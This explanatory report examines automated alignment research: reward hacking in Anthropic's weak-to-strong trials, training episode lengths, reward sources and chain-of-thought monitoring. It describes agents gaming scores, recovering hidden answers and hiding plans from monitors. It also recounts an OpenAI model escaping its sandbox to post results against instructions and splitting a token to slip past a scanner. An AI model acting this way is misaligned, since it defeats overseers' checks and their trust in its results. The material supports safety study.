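In the April study, agents repeatedly raised the PGR without solving the problem. Some exploited accidental patterns in the data. In mathematics, for example, the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so an agent could choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Others kept the luckiest of many random training runs or recovered the answers the researchers had hidden.

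Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for the whole project. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

The August study had stronger defences against cheating. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and the monitor read their code before each run. Afterwards, Claude models searched the 1,601 transcripts for cheating and found it in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in case chance gave it a higher score. The rest mostly involved training data that imitated a benchmark, or attempts to hide a forbidden plan from the monitor. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

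The true rate may be higher than 2.4%, because that figure counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. Opus 4.8 also made the final decision on flagged transcripts of its own copies, so it could have missed the same things twice. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but it warns that future models might not.

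### Outcome-gradable problems

Wen and colleagues call the weak-to-strong problem outcome-gradable, meaning that a score on held-out data can measure success. They chose it partly for this reason and note that most alignment research today is not outcome-gradable. The August study used ten more problems of this kind, so its results don't measure how well agents would do on a question such as whether a safety test is worth running.

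Even the weak-to-strong problem can be graded by outcome only because it is a stand-in for supervising a superhuman system. The server could calculate a PGR because the researchers had the correct answers and hid them from the agents. Supervisors of a superhuman system would have no such answers, so they would have to trust a method that worked on smaller models to work on theirs too.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from "proposing and executing ideas to designing evals" (evaluations). If agents can test hundreds of ideas cheaply, the scarce skill is designing a score that rises only with real progress on the problem. Anthropic says, slightly more cautiously, that evaluation could become the bottleneck. It adds that agents might make up for their weaker "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work, by testing many ideas.

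The August study is good evidence that the evaluation's design matters this much. Chen and colleagues gave one team a single prompt-injection benchmark instead of the usual set. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% on one it had not seen and −12% on another, where the trained model did worse than the untrained one. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark had the same problem.

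In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring method reached a safety score of 48, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. They had expected this problem and set up a check for it in advance. The best method they accepted scored 21.6.

The claim about the bottleneck is weaker for problems that nobody knows how to score. Designing an evaluation is a fuzzy task, and neither study asked agents to do it. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or rare. Others may appear only after a model has been working for days, so agents could not test hundreds of fixes at 30 minutes each. In both cases, alignment research could fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

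Chen and colleagues argue that their setting is comparatively safe to automate because they use benchmarks to test whether a fix works. Bowkis and colleagues had warned of errors that human judgment can miss. But people chose the benchmarks, and someone still has to interpret the results. Bowkis and colleagues describe the goal of automated alignment research as an overall safety assessment, and the percentage of a gap closed is not enough to make that assessment.

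Anthropic suggests that if agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many subjects, developers might get past this limit by using those methods to train agents to evaluate fuzzier work, such as the choice of a research project. The methods would have to transfer reliably, but in April the best one's score fell by half when it was moved from chat to code.

### Research logs as training data

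Wen and colleagues suggest training future automated alignment researchers on the logs of these trials, which they call "directly useful as training data". Human researchers usually publish what worked and leave out the promising ideas that failed, but the agents' logs include every failed experiment and every setting that didn't help. People and agents could also search the logs to avoid repeating mistakes.

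The post doesn't specify the form of this training. A developer could train a model to imitate the agents' more successful work, or to predict which experiments will fail. Chen and colleagues propose something similar to the second option, a model that forecasts whether a method will work before anyone runs it. This would help most with slow and expensive experiments. Their study produced suitable data, because the agents wrote a description of each method before they received its score.

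An agent trained on the April logs could learn to pick lucky runs and recover hidden answers as well as to do research. Developers could filter the logs, but a filter removes only the cheating that somebody has noticed. The logs also come entirely from outcome-gradable problems, so they contain many examples of how to raise a score and few, if any, of how to decide whether the score measures the right thing.

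## How long the training episodes are

No AI developer appears to have published how long its research agents' training episodes last. The length matters for safety because it determines how far ahead an agent has a reason to plan. If an agent is scored after an hour, it gains nothing from a plan that produces results a week later.

Developers' public statements vary widely in how much they reveal about the length of training episodes. A direct statement gives a figure, and an indirect one describes training in a way that narrows the range of possible lengths. Many of the best-known figures measure how long a finished model runs in use, so they don't show how long training episodes are.

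### "A week or a month at most"

The only direct statement on episode length comes from Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. In the transcript of his 80,000 Hours interview, he said that developers would not use reinforcement learning on year-long attempts, and that maybe they would use it "over a week or a month at most". The summary that Wiblin published with the interview has wording Shah did not use, "for now, we're running [reinforcement learning] over a week at most", and his statement often circulates in that form.

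The summary presented a guess about future training as a fact about current training, and changed the maximum from a month to a week. It also kept Shah's "we" without its context. He was speaking for himself and replying to a general argument about how developers might accidentally teach AI systems to deceive them, so he most likely meant AI developers in general. His remark is an informed guess about the upper limit and does not disclose how Google trains its models.

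The remark also predates the interview's release in June 2026, since Wiblin gives the recording date as 4 December 2025. Shah said in the same conversation that reinforcement learning over many steps and a reasonably long period had "only really started this year", to varying degrees at different companies. Practice may have changed a great deal since then.

Shah used the figure to argue that training is unlikely to produce a model that wants to take over the world. He agreed that flawed feedback could easily teach a model to deceive. But if each attempt lasts a week, he would expect the model to learn to get a high score by the end of that week, by cheating if necessary. Seeking power over the world only makes sense for much longer-term goals. He acknowledged that deception learned on short tasks might generalize to long ones, and that he had no argument to rule this out.

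His reasoning would still apply to month-long episodes, although the model would then learn to seek reward over a month. That is much less ambitious than the goals he had in mind, but a month is long enough for a research agent to arrange a whole project around its final score.

### What OpenAI has said about training for long tasks

OpenAI has twice described training for long tasks without giving an episode length. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the coding model as OpenAI's first to be "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". A context window is the amount of text a model can work with at once, including its own reasoning and the output of its tools. When a session approaches the limit, the model prunes its history, keeps the most important parts and continues in a fresh window, which OpenAI calls compaction. The model can repeat this until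 the task is finished, working through millions of tokens.

To learn which parts of the history to keep, a model needs practice at continuing from its own summaries, so some of its training attempts probably ran past the end of one context window. If a window holds 200,000 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second, it would take about 67 minutes to fill the window with its own text. Tool outputs would fill it sooner, but waiting for programs to run would add time. On these assumptions, an attempt that crossed several windows might last a few hours.

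Even that is uncertain, because OpenAI could have trained the model with an artificially small context window, or started attempts from a summary of earlier work. "Natively trained" could also cover imitation of worked examples, not only reinforcement learning. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists the kinds of agentic task used to train the underlying reasoning model, including software engineering, mathematics, research and medicine, but not how long they took. OpenAI observed the finished model working for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations, but that doesn't show how long its training episodes were.

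The other account is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. It describes what happened when the company gave staff limited, monitored access to an internal model it had trained for long-running tasks. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

In one test, the model was told to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps and to post the results only to Slack. It found a real improvement, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and submitted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

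In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that evaluated them. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never saw the whole token. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. OpenAI pointed out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the result is not.

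OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, made long sessions easier for users to inspect, and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity, although one example was a command that, had it not timed out, would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop.

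OpenAI had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts (a rollout is one attempt by the model), so it also trained the model for this ability. The resulting model "remained aligned through longer rollouts". But the training rollouts need not have been long. OpenAI could have taken the record of a long session, with an instruction near the beginning, and trained the model only on its next few actions.

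According to *OpenAI’s plan for an automated AI researcher*, Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in March 2026 that OpenAI was training models on harder tasks that force them to manage large context windows and divide work into subtasks. These tasks are likely to take longer than the ones they replaced, but he seems to have given no figure.

Lecture slides from Stanford's 2026 reinforcement learning course, CS224R, show working times for models in use rising from seconds for OpenAI's o1 to minutes for o3, hours for a model that reached gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and days or weeks for current scaffolds (the software that coordinates a model's work). In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, OpenAI's Noam Brown predicted that models would go from thinking for three minutes to three hours, then three days, then three weeks.

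| Statement | What it describes | Evidence on episode length |
|---|---|---|
| Shah to 80,000 Hours: "a week or a month at most" | Future training, probably by developers in general | Direct, but a guess at the maximum |
| Shah to 80,000 Hours: long multi-step training "only really started this year" | Training across the industry in 2025 | Indirect: long episodes were new |
| Leike in 2023: a "few thousand tokens" for a small task | A plan for OpenAI's alignment researcher | Indirect: short, if each task was one episode |
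| OpenAI: training across several context windows | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Indirect: some attempts probably exceeded one window |
| OpenAI: training to remember instructions on long rollouts | The internal long-running model | Indirect: long records, but perhaps short attempts |
| OpenAI: actions over "hours, days, or even weeks" | Models in use | Silent |
| Stanford CS224R: seconds to weeks | Models in use | Silent |
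| Anthropic: runs of 60 hours, and 800 combined agent-hours | Existing Claude models doing research | Silent |

OpenAI's "weeks" is compatible with the "week at most" in the summary of Shah's interview, because OpenAI was describing use and Shah was describing training. The difference is therefore not evidence that OpenAI trains on longer episodes than its rivals.

### Must a system that works for weeks train for weeks at a time?

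OpenAI wants a system by March 2028 that can carry out large research projects with much more autonomy than its research intern. Such projects can take weeks, so it is tempting to conclude that the training episodes must last weeks too. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The system will need weeks by the clock to finish a project.
2. Work in training takes as long as the same work in use.
3. A model cannot learn to work for weeks from shorter attempts.
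4. Every attempt in training has to run from the beginning of a project to the end before the model can learn from it.

The time an agent takes to finish a task can be much shorter than the time a person would need, so it is a mistake to equate the two, as the opening premise does. Suppose a project would take a skilled researcher four weeks, or 160 working hours. An agent that works five times as fast would need 32 hours, and several agents could divide the work and finish sooner. Faster work and more agents would not shorten an experiment that itself takes weeks, such as training a large model.

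Developers can shorten many of these experiments during training by having the agent practise on small models, where an experiment finishes in minutes. Anthropic's August study used training runs of about 30 minutes on one chip. But an agent that can repeat every experiment cheaply has little reason to learn to be as careful as a researcher is before starting one that costs millions of dollars.

The remaining premises are about how models learn. Long episodes slow down training, so developers have a strong reason to look for ways around these premises.

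### How many updates fit into a year

If episodes must finish before each update, their length limits how many successive updates the model can receive in a year (8,760 hours). The table uses 1,000 updates as an example and leaves out the time needed to calculate each one.

| Episode length | Successive updates in a year | Time for 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 8,760 | 42 days |
| One day | 365 | 2.7 years |
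| One week | 52 | 19 years |

The beginning of March 2028 is about 77 weeks after OpenAI's announcement of its research intern in September 2026. If OpenAI trained only on week-long episodes and waited for each group to finish before starting the next, it could make about 77 updates in that time.

More computers do not remove this limit. A developer can run 10,000 attempts side by side for a week, but the same version of the model makes all of them, so the result is still one change to the weights. The extra attempts give a more accurate estimate of what that change should be. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so 10,000 attempts give an estimate ten times as precise as 100.

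The improved model then has to try the task before anyone can see what it does differently. Suppose an agent always corrupts its data on the first day. Running ten thousand copies will provide excellent evidence about how to avoid this mistake, but almost none about the decisions a competent agent faces on the fifth day. The agent can't practice those decisions until an update has fixed the first mistake.

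The same distinction applies when a trained model works on a problem. Stanford's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on a talk by Brown, explains that a chain of thought is serial because later tokens depend on earlier ones. Running many attempts in parallel takes less time for the same amount of computation, but may use it less efficiently than one well-directed search.

A developer could stagger the attempts, starting a new group every hour so that one also finishes every hour. After the first week, this would allow 8,760 updates a year even with week-long episodes. But each update would use attempts made by a week-old version of the model. Because an update would not affect any finished attempt until a week later, the model would still need a week to learn anything that builds on an earlier lesson. The developer could also make several updates from one group of attempts, but the attempts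 become less informative as the model diverges from the version that produced them.

Longer episodes also cost more, and Brown named cost as one of his two concerns about longer thinking. At roughly $22 per agent-hour, the rate in Anthropic's April trial, a week-long attempt would cost about $3,700. A thousand attempts for each of 52 updates would cost about $190 million. A large developer could perhaps afford this, but spending more would not increase the number of weeks available for training.

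These figures make it unlikely that a developer would teach a research agent mainly through week-long episodes. A developer might still use them to refine a model that had already learned most of its skills elsewhere, since a few dozen updates might be enough for that. A more practical programme would use many short episodes and fewer long ones.

### Generalizing from shorter episodes

A model may be able to work for longer than any of its training episodes lasted. An agent with a 1% chance each hour of making a mistake that ruins the project would have a 79% chance of getting through a day, but only an 18% chance of getting through a week. If training in one-hour episodes reduced the hourly risk to 0.1%, its chance of getting through the week would rise to 85%.

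This calculation assumes that every hour carries the same risk, but OpenAI's experience with its long-running model shows why that may be false. A model becomes more likely to forget an early instruction as the session grows, and one-hour episodes may never reveal this. OpenAI reduced the problem by training for it specifically, so a developer may only need to add exercises for the weaknesses that long runs expose. But the developer has to discover those weaknesses first, and OpenAI discovered some only when its staff used the model.

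Shah told 80,000 Hours that reinforcement learning had generalized to other tasks less widely than he thought it might. He said models had become substantially better at working autonomously, but he attributed this partly to companies training them for it.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes a stronger position in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, arguing that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organizations, and that this limits the speed of progress. Ajeya Cotra asks in reply whether models could instead transfer what they learn in areas where data is easy to collect. For a research agent, the answer may depend on the skill. Debugging an experiment takes much the same ability in a short project as in a long one, but knowing when to abandon a promising direction may be harder to learn from tasks that last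 only a few hours.

Pretraining may also help models handle longer tasks, even without much scaling of reinforcement learning. In Pachocki's April 2026 interview, a speaker says that pretraining alone makes models more consistent and gives them some idea of what good unfinished work looks like.

The transcripts differ on who said this. CEOInterviews.AI's version of *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* attributes the remark to the host, while The Transcript Desk's edited version of the same interview attributes it to Pachocki. The speaker was almost certainly Pachocki, because in the raw transcript in Chiang's *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, the remark continues directly into "I'm quite optimistic about that", and the host then comments on "your mental model".

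Pachocki offered no measurements, so the remark is evidence of what he expects, not of how much pretraining helps. He also described reinforcement learning as a way to make models learn more efficiently in context, that is, from what they read and try during the current session, with no change to their weights. A model that acquired this skill in day-long episodes could keep learning throughout a month-long project if what it learned survived each compaction. In April he thought models that could work autonomously for a couple of days were not far away.

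### Learning before the project ends

A developer can also update the model while an attempt is running, by using a critic to predict the final reward. If the prediction rises from 0.40 on Monday evening to 0.55 on Tuesday evening, the algorithm can credit Tuesday's actions with the difference and adjust the weights that night, and it can repeat this every day of a four-week project. Proof that a developer used month-long episodes would therefore not show that its model improved only once a month.

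The weakness is the critic, which has to learn what early signs predict good results. If it learns only from these projects, the first results arrive after four weeks, and until then its predictions may be little better than guesses.

Another approach is to save a project a day before its end and start many new attempts from that point, so that each attempt receives the real final score after a day of work. Once the agent can finish projects well, training can move to earlier starting points. However, a person or another model must first do the work that precedes each starting point, and attempts from the beginning still take the full four weeks.

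Alternatively, a developer can treat each day's work as an episode and score it separately. This is close to Leike's 2023 proposal that people judge a suggested research direction before the project is over. Pachocki named two problems for tasks that are longer and harder to measure: making models work for a very long time, and teaching them to evaluate partial progress.

He thinks long tasks and hard-to-evaluate tasks are difficult for much the same reason. A mathematics problem may have a clear criterion of success, but if it takes a year to solve, it is still unclear what to do on the first day. One agent might spend that day discovering that the three obvious approaches fail, while another writes ten pages of correct results that lead nowhere. A grader that counted correct results would reward the second agent, although the first had made more progress.

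Daily scoring therefore provides more frequent but less reliable feedback than a single score at the end of the year. Pachocki reported encouraging signs that reinforcement learning can scale to these more general tasks, but gave no results in the interview. In mathematics, a developer can check the daily scores against the finished proof, but much alignment research has no equivalent, so even a year-long episode might end without a reliable score.

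## Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning makes an agent better at whatever its grader scores highly, so the source of the reward largely decides which parts of research the agent learns. There are five main sources:

- Automatic checks: a program runs tests on the agent's code, verifies a formal proof or compares an answer with a known one.
- A score on held-out data: a program measures how well the agent's method works on examples the agent has not seen.
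- A model with written criteria: a language model grades the work against a rubric, which lists what a good answer to one task should contain, or a specification, which sets general rules.
- Human preference: people rate the work or choose the better of two attempts, and a reward model often learns to predict their choices.
- Later real-world success: the reward depends on what happens after the work is finished, such as whether a new material performs as predicted.

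### Automatic checks, and why OpenAI used mathematics

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained deep research, a version of o3 that searches the web and writes reports. The training used reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, which ranged from questions with known answers to open-ended questions with rubrics. A reasoning model graded the answers to both kinds.

So even the comparison with a known answer involved a model's judgment. This is often unavoidable because the same answer can be written in many ways. For example, the grader in *SciLENS* (2026), which trains agents to find and combine scientific evidence, accepts different units and different names for the same thing.

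In OpenAI's product, "research" means finding and combining published information. The system card doesn't show that OpenAI uses the same graders for agents that design and run experiments.

In *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Jakub Pachocki said mathematics had been the "North Star" for OpenAI's reasoning models because it is easier to tell whether someone has solved a mathematics problem than whether they have written good software. Mathematics problems can also be as hard as anyone likes and still have a definite answer. OpenAI could see exactly where its models fell short, first on simple problems and then, once they could solve those, on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

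A definite answer can still take a lot of work to check. Pachocki said that OpenAI now has to find specialists to tell it whether some of its models' proofs are correct. If the proof is in a formal language, a program can verify it, but someone must still check that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

By spring 2026 OpenAI's models had reached research-level mathematics. Pachocki had seen one produce, in about an hour, ideas he would have been proud to come up with in a week or two. He said OpenAI was now focusing on how useful its next models would be in the real world, because he believed they were good enough to change how people work, especially in research. He still thought mathematical reasoning carried over to AI research.

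He now watches for a different milestone, an insight that would intrigue him if it came from someone on his team. There is no answer key for that, so recognizing it takes expert judgment, which the old milestone mostly didn't require.

Pachocki was describing how OpenAI measures and directs its progress, which may differ from how it rewards its models. He did not say how much of the training used mathematics, or that OpenAI now has a reward for usefulness.

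**Scores on held-out data.** Developers can automatically check a method by scoring it on held-out data, even when nobody knows the best method in advance. In Anthropic's trials, Claude models that had already been trained received these scores as feedback and sometimes gamed them. The scores were not used as a training reward.

### A model with written criteria

Rubrics let developers reward work that has no single correct answer. Trainers often mix them with simpler measures. For a research agent that writes reports, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses

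$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

The terms score the report's content, its format, its citations and the agent's use of search. Suppose two reports earn full marks for format and search. One scores 0.6 on the content rubric and 0.5 on citations, for a total of 0.70. The other scores 0.8 on the content rubric but only 0.1 on citations, for a total of 0.72. These weights would train the agent to write reports like the second, even though its citations are much worse.

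Developers also use written criteria to grade conduct. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that one of the two main ways to train for alignment is to reward aligned behaviour while the model learns to achieve goals. The grader, "usually" an AI, checks whether the model's actions agree with a preference model, a "spec" or a "constitution". OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its a constitution. Pachocki was describing current methods in general and didn't identify the grader for any particular model.

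He thought this approach could work very well in the average case, but that it depended heavily on which situations the training covered. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they respected a rule against manipulating people, but they took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of their training.

OpenAI says the alignment improvements in GPT-6 Astra include changes to "our grading during reinforcement learning". Better grading of conduct could make a research agent safer to use, but it would not teach the agent which experiments are worth running, so an agent that follows every rule could still produce useless research.

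### A rubric reward for research plans

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) tried to reward research quality directly. The project came largely from Meta's AI laboratory. The model received a research goal and wrote a plan for reaching it. A grader then scored the plan without anyone running the experiments.

For machine learning, the team built 6,872 training tasks from papers accepted at two major conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. The procedure was as follows:

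1. A language model reads a paper and picks out up to three new insights. For each, it describes the problem the researchers faced, lists 15 criteria that a good plan must meet, and writes a reference solution.
2. Another model reduces each list to ten criteria and keeps the best task from each paper.
3. The model in training, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, writes eight plans for the goal.
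4. A frozen copy of that Qwen model, saved before training, grades the plans. The copy can see the criteria and the reference solution, but the planner cannot.

One goal was to develop an automated method that repeatedly revises and improves the instructions language models read before using software tools. One hidden criterion was that the method should work out when to stop. The copy grading the plan might never have thought of this requirement itself, but once it has the criterion, it only needs to check whether the plan includes a stopping rule. Criteria like this let a model usefully grade plans written by a model at least as strong as itself.

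A criterion counts as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also follows seven general guidelines, which ask for things like specific details, good reasons and reasonable cost. The reward is

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{criteria satisfied}}{\text{total criteria}} - \text{penalty}$$

The penalty is 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or not in the required format, and 0 otherwise. A plan that meets seven of ten criteria gets a reward of 0.7, or −0.3 if it is too long. In early experiments without the limit, plans grew much longer, because a long plan is more likely to touch on each criterion and model judges tend to favour length.

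Training a smaller model simply to imitate the reference solutions cut the share of criteria it satisfied from 12% to 3.4%, while the best version of rubric training raised that share to 29.7%.

### What the experts thought

Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the trained model with plans from the original one. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and its plans scored 7.9 out of 10 on average, against 7.3 for the original model's. The experts also rated 84% of the automatically written criteria as necessary for a good plan.

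The trained model did worse on practicality. Its plans won only 36% of the comparisons on feasibility and 44% on whether it was clear how to carry them out. Training had made the plans more thorough but more complicated.

The grader was probably responsible. During training, the frozen copy's scores for efficient use of money and effort rose, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell. Claude Sonnet 4 is a stronger model that had helped select the training tasks but did not supply the reward. After about 120 training steps, the two models' overall scores also began to diverge. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the copy to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100 for their main results.

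Goel and colleagues could see the problem because they had a stronger model to check the grader. A developer training the most capable model has no stronger one, and they say human experts would then have to check the grader. A developer of automated alignment researchers could be in that position, and the checking would be harder because experts often disagree about what good alignment research looks like.

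Even the stronger models agreed only loosely with the experts. Goel and colleagues compared the majority verdict of three frontier models with the experts' consensus and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Random grading errors partly cancel out over many attempts, but training will reinforce a consistent preference for superfluous detail.

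*PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model could infer 31% of the criteria in the machine-learning dataset from the research question alone, so a planner could earn part of its reward by restating the question. Some of the overlap between the criteria and the question was deliberate, because a plan should respect the constraints in its goal. The general guidelines should stop the grader from rewarding a vague restatement, but only if the grader applies them strictly.

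Wang and colleagues reduced the share to 3.7% by writing each question from a paper's aims and background, and the reference answer from its methods and experimental design. Before the usual reinforcement learning, they also trained the model with word-by-word guidance from a copy of itself that had been given the criteria. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.7 to 38.6, compared with 35.9 when the criteria were used only as a reward. Models assigned these scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether experts would prefer the plans.

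### Human preference

OpenAI's 2022 alignment strategy relied mainly on human preference for reward, and its 2023 plan would have given the human judges AI assistants. Anthropic also has human preference data, including the records of helpful replies it used in its April 2026 trial. Few people can judge alignment research well, though many can judge ordinary replies.

In the study by Goel and colleagues, experts spent 225 hours comparing 200 plans. One pass through the 6,872 training goals, with eight plans for each, would produce about 55,000 plans. Comparing each plan with just one other, at 45 minutes a pair, would take one expert more than 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work.

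A developer can instead collect a smaller number of human judgments and train a model to apply them more widely. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics that reflect human preferences, and another model uses those rubrics to score an agent's reports. Unlike with an ordinary reward model, people can read the criteria and remove bad ones. But if the people who supplied the preferences overlooked a problem, the rubrics may leave it out too.

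### Later real-world success

A reward based on later success would measure what developers ultimately want, but it can take years to learn whether research succeeded. Trainers who cannot wait that long have to predict success from early signs or from records of past work.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as the measure of success. They built about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and trained models to pick the paper with more citations. The reward was 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. Its accuracy was 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were published after those in the training data.

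A smaller model trained the same way then became the grader for a model that proposes research ideas. The grader compares every idea in a group with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. For example, an idea that beats five of the seven others gets a reward of 5/7. A panel of three language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's 81.5% of the time.

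The citation data seems to explain only part of this gain. When Tong and colleagues used a grader that had not been trained on citations, the trained model still won 73% of the time. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from learning what language models in general rate highly, and the panel that judged the ideas was also made up of language models. Nobody tested the ideas, so the study measured predicted success.

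Citations are also a doubtful measure for safety research. A paper that finds a flaw in one company's safety test might matter a great deal to that company but get few citations, while a popular but misleading benchmark could get thousands.

### An example: a new test for deception

Suppose an agent proposes a test for deception in models. The test gives a model an impossible programming task and then has it report to its user. The report counts as deceptive if the model claims success although its log shows that the program failed.

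The proposal has a serious weakness. A capable model may recognize the impossible task as a test and report honestly for that reason, then deceive people in ordinary use.

| Source of reward | What it would reward | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | The code runs, and each task really is impossible | Whether a false report is a lie or a mistake |
| Score on held-out data | The test separates honest models from models that researchers trained to deceive | Deceptive models unlike the ones researchers trained |
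| Model with a rubric | The proposal defines deception, controls for mistakes and meets the other criteria | Any weakness that the criteria leave out |
| Human preference | Alignment researchers prefer it to a rival proposal | Weaknesses that the researchers overlook, especially in a well-written proposal |
| Later real-world success | The test exposes deception in a model, and other evidence confirms it | Deception that nobody discovers |

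The worse of two tests could even get the higher held-out score. Suppose researchers have 100 honest models and 100 deceptive ones. The agent's test correctly flags 90 of the deceptive models and wrongly flags five honest ones, for an accuracy of 92.5%. A rival test, which disguises the task as ordinary work, correctly flags 75 deceptive models and wrongly flags five honest ones, for an accuracy of 85%.

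But the researchers' deceptive models may be too weak to recognize a test. If a more capable model recognized the impossible task four times out of five and behaved well whenever it did, the agent's test would catch it only 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2). The disguised test would still catch it 75% of the time if the disguise worked. An agent trained on the held-out score would learn to propose tests like the impossible task rather than disguised ones.

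A rubric could correct this by requiring evidence that models cannot tell the test from ordinary use. But if that were one of ten equal criteria, an agent that ignored it would lose only 0.1, the same as for omitting a minor detail. Someone would have to know that this criterion mattered more than the others. Goel and colleagues took their criteria from papers that already contained a solution to the problem, and there may be no such paper for a new kind of deception.

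Expert reviewers might spot the weakness if they have seen models recognize tests before. Training on their preferences could then reward proposals that anticipate problems neither the held-out data nor the rubric covers. Reviewers would be less help with a weakness new to the whole field.

Later success is an ambiguous basis for rewarding a deception test. If a developer uses the test, finds no deception and deploys the model, a lack of reported incidents could mean that the model is honest or that it is deceiving people successfully. If the reward depends on having no incidents, a test that never raises an alarm would earn it in both cases. Only discovered deception gives a clear signal, and a model that deceives well is less likely to be discovered.

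Combining the sources would help, because researchers can use a failure that one reveals to improve another. For example, if reviewers pointed out that models might recognize the task, researchers could add models that recognize it to the held-out set.

### What the disclosures leave out

OpenAI's February 2025 account of deep research covers a product for web research, and its other descriptions of training are more general. In the training section of the o3 and o4-mini system card, OpenAI says reinforcement learning teaches models to refine their thinking and recognize mistakes, but it does not name a grader. It describes the training of GPT-5's reasoning models in much the same words. These accounts don't show which sources of reward OpenAI used for its research intern, or how it weighted them.

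OpenAI says its staff still choose which ideas and results to pursue (Fortune, 2026). Those choices could become training data, since the company could record an expert's preference each time a researcher chose one agent's proposal over another. But OpenAI was explaining who controls its research, and its statement is not evidence that it trains models on those choices.

Pachocki's essay explains how developers grade a model's conduct. The most important gap is that it does not cover whether OpenAI rewards a model for the quality of its alignment research, for example by having experts score its proposals for new safety tests.

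Anthropic's trials used existing Claude models, so they do not show where the reward would come from if Anthropic trained a model to do alignment research. Google DeepMind plans to use amplified oversight to help people judge difficult work, but this does not show that the company already trains models on judgments of alignment research.

None of these statements shows whether any developer does this. To predict what such training would reward, outsiders would need to know who or what wrote the criteria, which model applied them, and how often human experts checked its scores.

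## Reward for outcomes or reward for the steps

A developer that has a grader must still decide which parts of the agent's work to score. OpenAI rewards the output of a model's reasoning and tries not to score the reasoning itself, so that the model gains nothing by hiding its intentions there. Some researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed scoring each step by how useful it looks to an overseer, so that the agent gains nothing from long plans the overseer does not understand. Both approaches are motivated by safety, and each has a drawback.

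### OpenAI's case for unscored reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring only its actions and answers. For example, the long-running model that OpenAI gave to staff wrote in its reasoning that it was getting around a security scanner.

Pachocki argues that developers can preserve this evidence by keeping it out of the reward. Suppose an agent writes, "The test answers are in this file, so I will copy them." If a grader penalizes that sentence, training may teach the agent to stop cheating or just to stop writing such sentences. If the reward depends only on the agent's final output, writing the sentence does not lower the reward. A monitor can still read the sentence, as long as the monitor's findings do not affect the reward.

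When OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid later pressure to supervise it. OpenAI also wanted to stop other developers from training their models on the text.

Pachocki claims only that this kind of training creates no direct incentive to hide. A model may also have bad tendencies that it can act on without written reasoning, and its chain of thought may not reveal them. Monitoring can cover the abilities that a model gains from written reasoning, which are probably a large part of what a research agent needs, since planning an experiment takes many steps.

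The rule doesn't specify how long an agent works before it receives a reward. Pachocki uses "outcomes" to mean whatever the reasoning leads to, whether one action or the result of a month-long project. A developer could score every experiment an agent runs without scoring its chain of thought.

### Approving a step before its result is known

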